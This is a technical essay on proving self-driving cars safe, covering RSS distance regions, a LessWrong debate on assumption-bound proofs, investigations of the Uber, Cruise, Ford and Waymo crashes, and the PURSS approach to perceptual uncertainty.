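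Within each region, engineers calculate the safe distance for the worst values the region allows. Koopman and colleagues give an example with both cars at 25 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 0.3 g. One set of regions covers a car in front that brakes at between 0.7 and 1.0 g.

| Braking the ego vehicle can count on | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 695.3 m |
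| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.5 to 0.6 g | 52.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| Over 1 g | 16.7 m |

The worked example, with braking rates of 5 and 8 m/s², falls in the 52.4-metre region. This distance is longer than 44.0 metres because it must allow for the weakest braking by the ego vehicle and the hardest by the car in front in that region. Narrower regions would bring the distance closer to 44.0 metres, but engineers would have to define and test more of them.

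On the road, the software estimates which region it is in and uses that region's rules. It can also allow for what is likely to happen. A child is unlikely to run out from between parked cars in the middle of the night, but the risk is higher when children are playing nearby, and the car should slow right down when a ball rolls into the street. In near-freezing weather, the car can switch to the rules for an icy region before it reaches a bridge, without having detected any ice. Outside all the regions it was designed for, it would usually fall back on a defensive routine such as stopping.

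This lets engineers test each region's worst case on a track, and a company can launch with a few cautious regions (under 20 km/h in most conditions, for instance) and add faster ones later. The proof uses no probabilities, which enter only when the software chooses the region. If the real conditions lie within the chosen region, other road users comply and the car works properly, no collision occurs. The risk from misjudged conditions is therefore no greater than the probability that the real conditions lie outside the chosen region.

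The method leaves that probability unproved. If the software chooses the 0.5 to 0.6 g region when the road belongs in the 0.3 to 0.4 g region, the car may follow at 52.4 metres when it needs 100.1. In the worst case, it hits the car in front at about 60 km/h. Conditions can also change during an emergency stop, when it is too late to increase the gap. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work and did not estimate how often a car would choose the wrong region.

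The method handles errors about grip better than missed objects. A region can include a range of friction values or speeds, so a moderate error may still leave the car in the right one. But a car that misses a stationary lorry will choose a region for an open road, because it relies on the same sensors to choose. Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only moving the uncertainty elsewhere, and reply that it is easier to work with in its new form. That seems right for weather and road surfaces, which change slowly and which maps and forecasts can help predict, but less convincing for a pedestrian the software has never detected.

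### The exchange on LessWrong

The same disagreement came up in September 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI safety. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim (2024) used self-driving cars to show that formal proofs can be useful in the physical world. His plan combined software built on a formally verified operating-system kernel, RSS to define safe driving, and standard reliability engineering to establish how often the sensors fail. In the original version, he wrote that if other cars obey the law, or all cars follow the rules, RSS cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

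A commenter named Oliver called this a misrepresentation. He argued that the road may be more slippery than the car estimates, that the software may misread the road layout even when the sensors work perfectly, and that an obstruction may force cars off the marked road for a few metres. In his view, RSS proves something about a "toy world", and the post passed over the difficult part, which is getting from there to real streets.

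Oliver was wrong to say that RSS doesn't mention pedestrians. Manheim pointed out that the RSS paper has rules for them, and Oliver then called that treatment cursory because it relies on assumptions about how pedestrians behave. Manheim replied that he had meant that the cars would only *cause* accidents if their sensors were wrong, and he changed the sentence. He said that a safe car, like a responsible driver, can't prevent every collision with someone who jumps into the road.

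The edit deals with reckless pedestrians but not with ice or worn brakes, which can cause a car with perfect sensors to crash into someone. Manheim reasonably left those to traditional engineering analysis, but this means sensor error is not the only remaining problem. Manheim and Oliver also seem to have meant different things when they talked about sensors. Manheim's plan relies mainly on known failure rates, error detection and redundancy, which suit a camera or radar unit that breaks. Oliver's misread road layout can occur even when every sensor works, because the error is in the software that interprets the image.

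Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, addressed this point in a comment on Manheim's post. Safety engineers traditionally work with the failure probabilities of components such as brakes and engines. He argued that extending this approach to perception requires software that can estimate its own uncertainty, so that the car can slow down when uncertainty is high. He regards this as a solved problem for aleatory uncertainty in familiar conditions. For epistemic uncertainty, the software has to detect new things, which it can do only if its internal representation separates them from familiar ones. Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee this separation. The same problem affects predictions about toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly invented kinds of scooter. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

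This seems correct as a claim about proof, since no theorem can list everything that might appear on a road. But a company can still estimate statistically how safe its cars are by measuring how often they miss pedestrians, even if it doesn't understand each miss. It can rely on that estimate as long as future roads resemble the ones it measured, and must update it as roads and software change. Dietterich himself recommended monitoring cars after deployment and investigating near misses, and warned that budget cuts and staff turnover often weaken such work.

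Manheim agreed with Dietterich's general claim but said it didn't affect the narrower task of designing cars that don't cause accidents. That is hard to accept, because a car that fails to recognise a new kind of scooter can cause an accident by any ordinary standard. Dietterich suggested using the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim then added "modulo assumptions" to his title.

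Another commenter doubted that provable code could supervise a neural network that drives, arguing that the code would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that RSS mostly requires limiting the car's speed, which is easy to check. His argument is stronger, at least when the object list is right, because Intel's RSS library already calculates such limits.

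### What a conditional proof isolates

The best defence of these proofs is to accept the objection and argue that stating the assumptions is useful. A proof establishes that the rules prevent a collision if the assumptions hold, so engineers can concentrate their tests on the assumptions. Without a proof, they have to test the whole car in traffic, and when it crashes they may not know whether the planning or the perception was at fault.

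As the error table above shows, underestimating the front car's speed wastes some road space but is otherwise safe, so engineers can worry mainly about overestimates. If they can show that the software never overestimates that speed by more than 2 m/s, adding 6.5 metres to the gap restores the guarantee at 25 m/s. PURSS, an extension of RSS, builds on error ranges like this one. No margin is enough when the software misses a vehicle, so engineers need to measure how often that happens.

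Hasuo points out that a proved rule stays proved and could remain in use for decades, so researchers can keep adding to a shared collection of such rules. Evidence about perception goes out of date much faster, because developers retrain their networks and use them on new roads.

Some assumptions can be checked while the car is driving. Strauss and Mitsch generate monitors from their proof that test whether the model allows each new set of measurements, given the previous set. If the model limits the front car to 8 m/s² and the sensors measure 9, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. The monitors are more useful for checking assumptions about braking and motion than for checking perception, because they use the same measurements as the rules. They can catch a sudden jump in a car's position, but they can't detect a car that the sensors never reported.

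The defence works only if developers state their assumptions precisely enough to test, and often they don't. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 that offer formal guarantees for software-controlled machines, and extracted 423 assumptions. They describe assumptions as connecting what has been proved about a model to what holds for the real machine. They found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified, and they call on researchers to describe and test them.

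*Argus* (2025) has the same weakness. The framework monitors an end-to-end driving system and takes over when it detects danger. Its formal guarantee relies on the monitor detecting every hazard in a defined set, "given accurate perception and dynamics". A test engineer can't tell from that phrase whether overestimating the front car's speed by 2 m/s would break the guarantee.

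## Three cases in which driving software misread what was ahead

Crash investigators can sometimes recover a car's records and compare its software's model of the surroundings with what was actually there. There is no public evidence that any of the cars below ran RSS or SFF, and Nvidia had not yet presented SFF when the first crash happened, so the results given for either check are inferences. The calculations use the parameters from the earlier worked example.

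### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the SUV was travelling at about 71 km/h in the right-hand lane. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded about her.

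| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
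| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of that type of object. It discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, as it repeatedly did with Herzberg, so it usually treated her as standing still. When a classification lasted long enough to accumulate some positions, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crossing, but only after continuously classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as stationary and planned to steer to her right, the direction she was walking in.

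The sensors detected her 4.4 seconds before the software recognised an emergency. The software misidentified her, which also made its estimate of her motion wrong.

Given the true state of the scene, RSS would have required the SUV to respond about three seconds before impact. At 20 m/s the SUV needed 57 metres to stop, and it was then about that far from Herzberg. Judging by the lane widths, she was walking at roughly 1.6 m/s, and by about the same moment she could no longer be relied on to stop before reaching the SUV's lane.

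Applied to the predicted paths, the same check would have found no danger until 1.5 seconds before impact, because she was predicted to stay in the next lane, out of the SUV's way. By then the SUV was 28 metres from her. If it had responded after half a second and braked at 5 m/s², it would still have hit her at about 51 km/h.

RSS might have done better than that, because it uses an object's current sideways speed and doesn't need a predicted path. If the object list contained her true sideways speed, even under the label "vehicle", the rule would have reacted at nearly the right time. The NTSB's table doesn't make clear what speed the software stored between label changes. The label would have mattered more under SFF, because a pedestrian's claimed set could have reached into the SUV's lane, while a vehicle's or bicycle's would have stayed in its own lane.

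The car's emergency braking failed as well as its perception. Uber had designed the software to withhold braking for one second in an emergency, defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. The company was worried about false alarms and relied on the human operator to step in. If the car could not avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

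The SUV was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. The police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Full braking from that moment would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the SUV might still have hit Herzberg, but the collision would have been far less severe than the actual one at 63 km/h. Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because under the build-up limit the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

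Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

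After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay, permitted hard braking to make a crash less severe, let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and left Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's own simulation, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time.

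Mobileye's Amnon Shashua responded to the crash before these details were public. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Mobileye slams 'new entrants' to field after fatal Uber crash*, he said Mobileye's software detected Herzberg about one second before impact when run on the low-quality police video. Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* argued that newcomers could not skip the long work of building accurate object detection. The point about experience may be fair, but Uber's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's system failed to work out what she was and where she was going, and then failed to brake.

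### Cruise, San Francisco, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The bus had two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software perceived both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car. The rear section then hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus slowed down, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to The Robot Report.

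Cruise attributes the crash to a prediction error. It doesn't give the length of the delay or the gap. It also doesn't give the speed that the software had recorded for the rear section, which determines whether a rule model would have helped.

If the software knew the rear section's current speed and was wrong only about what the bus would do next, either RSS or SFF would have protected the car, provided that the bus left enough room when it pulled out. A following-distance check doesn't use that forecast, because it always allows for hard braking by the vehicle in front. With both vehicles at 10 m/s, RSS requires a gap of 12.4 metres whether or not the software predicts that the bus will slow down. SFF's claimed sets don't depend on the forecast either.

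But the expected motion of the front section may also have distorted the estimate of the rear section's speed. If the bus had slowed to 5 m/s while the list still had it at 10, the required gap would be 17.0 metres, but the check would still accept 12.4. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the car would then hit the bus at about 25 km/h. Cruise's statement that the software "inaccurately determined that the bus was continuing to move forward" fits either explanation. Perception and prediction are hard to separate here anyway, since software can only infer the current position of something it can't see.

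Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, and it affected 300 driving systems. The company released a fix two days after the crash and determined that the problem would not recur. The filing doesn't explain what the new software does differently.

### Ford, Philadelphia, March 2024

The clearest record of a stopped car disappearing from the object list comes from Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed on certain motorways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise was travelling at 116 km/h through roadworks in Philadelphia where the limit was 72 km/h. It hit a Hyundai that had stopped in the Mustang's lane behind a disabled Toyota. The drivers of both stationary cars died.

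NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes data that the Ford's combined camera and radar software recorded five times a second. Two seconds before impact, the software listed a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and almost five metres to the right. The estimated time to collision with it was 7.3 seconds, which implies that it was travelling at about 22 m/s and so can't have been the Hyundai. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the software listed no vehicle at all. At 0.4 seconds it listed a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. There was no request for a collision warning until the last fifth of a second, and none for emergency braking at any point.

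The camera did capture the Hyundai. A low-resolution picture from one second before impact shows the car about 30 metres ahead, with what appears to be a person beside it.

RSS would have required a gap of 127 metres at this speed if it had used the true state, so the Ford should have begun its response about four seconds before impact. SFF's claimed sets would have met at about 100 metres, before any allowance for response time. Neither check would have called for intervention based on the software's own list until 0.4 seconds before impact, less than the half-second response time. RSS would have required only 57 metres at the speed limit, so the Ford could still have stopped if the software had detected the Hyundai much later.

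The failure was partly the result of a deliberate design choice. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford accepted more missed vehicles in exchange for fewer false detections, because signs, overpasses and bridge supports can look like stopped cars, and sudden braking for them could endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking could still respond, but only at the highest level of confidence. Even if the software had detected the Hyundai, a rule model that received its objects through the cruise control's filter would have had no data on it.

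The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by her phone. It also faulted Ford for allowing BlueCruise to run so far above the speed limit. The driver-monitoring system wrongly recorded, with high confidence, that she was attentive for the last five seconds. Her face was turned towards the road, but a picture shows her holding a dark object in front of her, and the system could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at something held up in her line of sight.

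The NTSB thought Ford's collision-avoidance system probably could not handle approaching a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The agency didn't report a fix for the missed detection. It recommended that BlueCruise in new cars work only with emergency braking switched on, limit speeding more strictly and monitor the driver better. A recent federal standard for emergency braking covers this kind of scenario.

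Eight days earlier, another Mach-E using BlueCruise had hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. The module that should have stored the software's detections recorded nothing, possibly because it lost power, so investigators could not establish whether the software had detected the Honda. No federal rule requires carmakers to record this information.

### Waymo's recalls, 2025 and 2026

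Waymo's public filings contain much less detail. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns cars that ran into gates, chains and similar barriers. The regulator NHTSA asked about seven such collisions that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 26 December 2024, more than four months before Waymo decided on the recall. Waymo says the new software significantly reduced the likelihood of these collisions.

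Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or how the system responded. If the software had listed a solid barrier across the lane, a following-distance or claimed-set check would have required the car to stop, and the fault lay in the response. If the software had missed the chain or classed it as something a car can drive through, both checks would have let the car continue. The filing doesn't specify which of these happened in any of the 16 collisions, what the software had listed or how late the cars reacted.

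In another case, the fault clearly came after detection. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that slowed down but did not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to drive through.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) again describes both kinds of fault. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo says that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, then updated the software on all its driverless vehicles in June so that they recognise roadworks better, give them more priority and slow down when they may be inside them. In November, Waymo issued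 two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, as Sinkewicz reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026).

A collision check can miss an error about a closed lane even when every object in the list is correct. If the lane is empty, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has nothing to keep a distance from, and the Safety Force Field has no other claimed set to check for overlap. Unless the software had also recorded that the lane was closed, neither check would rule out driving there at speed until a worker or a parked lorry appeared in the list.

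## PURSS: applying the rules to every credible state of the world

Uber's software in Tempe gave Elaine Herzberg one label at a time, each with at most one predicted path. In *PURSS* (2020), short for "perceptual uncertainty aware RSS", Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues from the University of Waterloo and Intel proposed an alternative. The perception software passes on every state of the road that remains credible, and the car may do only what RSS would allow in all of them. *PURSS* is a position paper, supported by reasoning rather than road trials.

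### Which errors matter

Let Safe(s) be the set of actions that the RSS rules allow when the true state of the road is s. Suppose the software reports a different state, s′. Under the PURSS definition, this error can cause a safety risk if Safe(s′) contains an action that is not in Safe(s), as Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*.

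In the worked example, with both cars at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 44.0 metres.

| True gap | Measured gap | Allowed by the measurement | Allowed in reality | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 60 m | Any action | Any action | None |
| 46 m | 43 m | Proper response only | Any action | Needless braking |
| 42 m | 45 m | Any action | Proper response only | Safety risk |

The ten-metre error is the largest and does no harm, while one of the three-metre errors could lead to a crash.

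This test is finer than Mobileye's count of safety-critical misses, which includes only dangerous situations that the software reports as safe. If the software detects a car drifting in from the left but misses a braking car ahead, it still reports danger. But its response to the first car may not include the braking that the second requires, and comparing the two sets of actions reveals that omission.

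The definition handles ghost objects less well. RSS lets a car brake hard when another vehicle is close behind, so braking for an object that isn't there counts as harmless under the definition, even though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat it as a danger.

Ordinary accuracy scores for object detectors do not measure how errors affect driving. Hoss and colleagues describe an alternative score, computed by running a planner on the detected objects and then on the true ones and measuring how much its outputs differ. Using this score would significantly change the ranking of entries in a public detection contest based on the nuScenes driving dataset.

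### From one state to a set of states

A conventional world model might list a pedestrian as standing still. If she has just started to walk at 0.1 m/s, that entry is precise but wrong. An imprecise world model keeps a set of possible states that includes both of these, plus any others needed for the set to contain the true state with a chosen probability, called the confidence level α.

The RSS rules then have to work on sets, an adaptation that Salay and colleagues call "lifting". Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a talk prepared while PURSS was under review, lists the steps:

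- A class becomes a broader class. If the software can't tell whether someone is walking or cycling, the entry becomes "pedestrian or cyclist".
- A continuous number, such as a speed, becomes an interval.
- A value from a fixed list becomes a set of values, so a traffic light may be "red or amber".
- Anything calculated from these entries, such as the safe distance, becomes an interval or a set as well.

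The car may take an action only if the action is in Safe(s) for every state s in the set. Nvidia's Safety Force Field treats measured intervals in much the same way, but PURSS also covers uncertain classes.

If the true state is in the set, every permitted action is safe in it, because PURSS permits only actions that the rules allow in every state in the set. The true state is in the set with probability α, so the permitted actions are safe with probability at least α. The real probability may be higher, since an action can be safe even when the true state lies outside the set. "Safe" here still depends on the limits that RSS assumes for other drivers.

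### The following distance with intervals

Suppose the software measures the front car's speed as 25 m/s, give or take 2 m/s, and the gap to within 1 metre. The ego vehicle knows its own speed exactly.

The front car's speed is now an interval from 23 to 27 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², the front car would travel between 33.1 and 45.6 metres before stopping. The other terms of the formula still add up to 83.1 metres, so the safe distance lies between 37.5 and 50.0 metres. The rear car must keep the largest of these distances, and the true gap may be a metre shorter than the measured one. The measured gap must therefore be at least 51.0 metres, compared with 44.0 metres for exact measurements.

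The confidence level has to apply to both intervals together. If each contains the true value 95 percent of the time, the chance that both do may be as low as 90 percent. With twenty such intervals and independent errors, all twenty would contain the true values only 36 percent of the time. Developers therefore need a higher confidence level for each interval than for the whole set, although many of the values won't affect what the car is allowed to do.

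Raising the confidence level widens the intervals. In an example from Salay and colleagues, the software estimates the front car's speed at 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. They give the ranges for 68 and 95 percent confidence. The other ranges below assume normally distributed errors, and the distances assume the ego vehicle is also travelling at 30 m/s.

| Chance that the range is wrong | Front car's speed | Safe distance |
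|---|---|---|
| Single estimate, no range | 30 m/s | 58.4 m |
| 32% | 29 to 31 m/s | 62.0 m |
| 5% | 28 to 32 m/s | 65.6 m |
| 10⁻⁴ | 26.1 to 33.9 m/s | 72.0 m |
| 10⁻⁹ | 23.9 to 36.1 m/s | 78.9 m |

Even the strictest level adds only about 20 metres, but the last row depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If the tracking software confuses two cars once in 10,000 measurements, its speed estimate could be wrong by 10 m/s or more, and an accurate 10⁻⁹ range would have to include such errors.

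### Coarse and fine categories

Czarnecki shows how the method can produce requirements for perception software. The broadest category, "any", covers everything that might be ahead. It divides into "no lane obstruction" and "lane obstruction", and an obstruction is either static or a vehicle that the car can follow. Depending on the category, the car may continue, stop or follow.

| Decision | Permitted chance of error | Accuracy | Share of driving time |
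|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lane obstructed? | 10⁻⁹ | Distance within 5 cm | 100% |
| Is the obstruction static or a vehicle to follow? | 10⁻⁴ | Distance within 25 cm, speed within 0.5 m/s | 90% |

At 25 m/s, a car that knows only that something is in its lane must be ready to stop behind a stationary object, which takes 83.2 metres including the 5 centimetres. If it also knows that the object is a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, to the accuracy in the second row, it needs only 45.8 metres. The car can therefore follow traffic normally when it has this information, and fall back on the more cautious distance when it doesn't.

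A car that follows at 45.8 metres, however, is relying on the finer category, so the bound on its safety is only 10⁻⁴. If the "vehicle" is really stationary, the worst case is an impact at about 70 km/h. To keep the 10⁻⁹ bound, the car would have to stay 83.2 metres back. The looser rate makes more sense for decisions in which a mistake would cause discomfort or a mild bump.

Whether 90 percent is good enough depends on when the lapses occur. If the car loses the finer category while following at 45.8 metres, the gap is 37 metres too short under the coarse rule and the car must brake. A single delay when the object first appears in the distance would do little harm, but short lapses every few seconds would make the car undrivable. Czarnecki acknowledges that developers must consider uncertainty over time, because some kinds of information become certain later than others.

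The 5-centimetre requirement looks stricter than necessary at motorway speed. Allowing an error of 2 metres would raise the stopping distance only from 83.2 to 85.1 metres. Engineering effort would be far more useful for detecting whether the lane is obstructed at all.

Like Mobileye's failure rates, these figures need a unit. At ten decisions a second, a rate of 10⁻⁹ errors per decision allows one error in about 28,000 hours.

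### Where the confidence figure comes from

Salay and colleagues expect learned components to report their own uncertainty, "as long as they are calibrated", meaning that the reported confidence matches how often the software is right. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a detector that reports pedestrians with 80 to 90 percent confidence when a pedestrian is present in only 70 percent of those cases. This detector is overconfident, so a set of credible states based on its figures would be too small.

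One way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to run the same image through several versions of it. Czarnecki uses a measure based on entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread. If every version gives "pedestrian" and "cyclist" 50 percent each, each version's entropy is 1 bit, and so is the entropy of their averaged probabilities. The difference is zero, which suggests that the image itself is ambiguous. If half the versions are certain of "pedestrian" and the other half of "cyclist", each version's entropy is zero, but the entropy of the averaged probabilities is still 1 bit, so the difference is 1 bit. This disagreement between versions suggests that the network hasn't learned enough about such images.

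This works only if the versions disagree, but networks trained on the same data may all be confidently wrong about something new. Czarnecki considers methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs "still far from being useful in practice".

A network's estimate also reflects only some causes of uncertainty. Czarnecki and Salay identify seven factors, suggest ways to measure them and recommend monitoring four on the road as well as during development.

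| Factor | Possible measurement | Monitor on the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition of the concept | Expert review, disagreement between labellers | No |
| Situations missing from the data | Coverage statistics, further field testing | No |
| Difficulty of the scene | Distance, occlusion, lighting, clutter | Yes |
| Limits of the sensors | Tests of how sensor properties affect the result | Yes |
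| Labelling mistakes | Comparison of labellers | No |
| What the network has learned | The network's own confidence estimates | Yes |
| Differences between training and the road | How often inputs look unlike the training data | Yes |

The factors the car can't monitor may still make its confidence figure wrong. For instance, if the labellers left out children on toy scooters, a network could be perfectly calibrated against the test labels but overconfident on a real street.

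Testing can expose poor calibration at moderate confidence levels but becomes impractical for error rates as low as 10⁻⁹. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 10⁻⁴, engineers need about 30,000 independent examples without an error, and for 10⁻⁹ they need about three billion. Consecutive video frames don't count as independent, because a pedestrian who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next.

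More recent statistical methods have the same limit. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2026) notes that earlier uncertainty-aware perception lacked guarantees for finite data, and uses conformal prediction to help fill that gap. In its basic form, this method measures a model's errors on calibration examples and makes the predicted ranges wide enough to cover a chosen share of those examples. New cases then fall within the ranges at least that often on average, provided they come from the same distribution. With n calibration examples, however, the smallest error rate the basic method can usefully guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of 10⁻⁴ takes 9,999 examples, and 10⁻⁹ takes almost a billion.

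The average can also hide poor performance in difficult conditions. If a tenth of the driving is at night, ranges that are right 99 percent of the time by day and 59 percent at night are right 95 percent of the time overall. *Perceive with confidence* (2025) also pursues statistical assurances for robots that navigate with learned perception. However, a guarantee at 95 or 99 percent is far below Czarnecki's requirement for lane obstructions.

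Czarnecki concluded that machine learning "currently cannot be assured to certainty levels required for collision avoidance". In the talk, he recommends it for reducing risk further ahead, which might include slowing down early near a playground. On that view, the 10⁻⁹ decision about whether the lane is obstructed would need support from something other than a learned detector.

### Objects that were never detected

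The lane-obstruction hierarchy can, at least in principle, cover an object that is missing from the object list, which intervals around listed objects cannot do. This is because the software must support "no lane obstruction" at the 10⁻⁹ level, and an empty list isn't enough. Until the software can rule out an obstruction, the state remains "any", which includes a stopped car, so the ego vehicle must be able to stop.

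This could have made a large difference in Tempe. Uber's software classified Herzberg as an unknown object 5.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 100 metres away. If "unknown object" had included pedestrians who might walk into the SUV's lane, the lifted rules would have required the SUV to allow for that possibility while it still had plenty of room to stop.

The Philadelphia crash is a harder case. Ford's software listed no vehicle for a second while the Hyundai stood in the lane ahead. PURSS would have helped only if the software had also recorded that it could not confirm the lane was clear. If a detector misses a car and reports with high confidence that the road is empty, none of the states PURSS considers will include the car, and every action the rules then allow may be wrong.

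Researchers are still working on how to handle uncertainty about whether an object exists. Tolksdorf (2026) explains that uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is present, or about her current and past positions, may cause a system to predict her path badly and make the wrong decision about intervening.

### The cost in caution

Salay and colleagues write that developers can raise the confidence level "to get as safe as you want", but that the car may then make less progress, a trade-off they left to future work. The safety claim is true only if the confidence figures remain accurate at the higher level.

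The extra distance this requires is easiest to see when a car merges. Suppose all the cars are five metres long and travel at 25 m/s, and the driver behind follows the same RSS parameters. With exact measurements, the ego vehicle needs 44.0 metres in front and 44.0 behind, so the space between the other two cars must be at least 93 metres, including the ego vehicle's own length. If the software knows both speeds to within 2 m/s and both gaps to within 1 metre, it needs 51.0 metres in front and 57.0 behind, which raises the total to 113 metres. Drivers in busy traffic merge into much shorter spaces. Czarnecki notes that a car following RSS already negotiates merges more cautiously than people do.

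There is little evidence on how much a car gains from knowing how uncertain its perception is. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) studies this question for a driving agent that learns by trial and error, and reports finding no earlier work on the effect of giving such an agent this information. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) approaches the trade-off differently, by setting a threshold for the risk that the safe distance is too short.

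### How much harm an error can do

PURSS doesn't distinguish by severity between the errors it counts as risks. It treats overestimating the gap by 2 metres the same as mistaking a stopped car for a moving one, although in the earlier example the first led to a worst-case impact at 16 km/h and the second to one at 71 km/h.

Salay and colleagues had already proposed a measure that distinguishes them, called incurred severity. Let π(s) be the action that the planner chooses in state s, and let H(s, a) be the worst harm that action a could cause in that state. If the true state is s and the software reports s′, the incurred severity is

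H(s, π(s′)) − H(s, π(s))

This is the extra harm the car risks because of the error. In their case study, which Hoss and colleagues summarise, the value is zero when the software classifies a pedestrian correctly. If the software classifies her as a cyclist and the planner is less careful around cyclists, the value is likely to be positive.

The measure requires the planner's policy, π, which may be unavailable to whoever tests the perception software. PURSS instead assumes only that the planner obeys the RSS rules. This makes PURSS easier to apply, but it does not show how severe each error is. The case study covers only misclassification, leaving missed objects and wrong measurements to later work. Estimating risk from severity would also require data on how often each situation occurs on real roads.

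### Errors that last several frames

A car can usually tolerate missing an object in one video frame, but misses become dangerous when they last long enough to change what the car does. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds a safety argument around such sequences of errors, which it calls hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a series of errors that would cause a crash in that situation. For example, a car waiting to turn left may miss an oncoming car for several frames and pull out in front of it.

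They wanted to connect a detector's performance with a car's crash rate. An earlier template for safety arguments had given a sample target for the vehicle, "at most 89 crashes per million miles", and a sample result for the detector, correct identification of traffic lights in 87 percent of images, but no argument connecting the two.

In the 2021 method, engineers start with a limit on the probability of crashes caused by misperception, assuming that the rest of the system works as designed. They divide this limit among the hazardous patterns. For each pattern, they estimate how often the driving situation arises and how often the errors occur, and they must show that the pattern includes every sequence of errors that would be dangerous in that situation. They then split the error rate by conditions that affect perception, and split it again into rates for single frames, which they can measure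 on test data. Every step in the argument from these measurements back to the crash limit is deductive.

This improves on requiring 10⁻⁹ in every frame, because it takes into account that most misses do no harm. But the calculation has to allow for errors that persist from frame to frame. Suppose a detector misses an oncoming car in 10 percent of frames, and ten misses in a row are enough to cause a crash. The probability of missing the car in every frame of a given run of ten is 10⁻¹⁰ if the misses are independent, but may be close to 10 percent if the same glare causes all ten.

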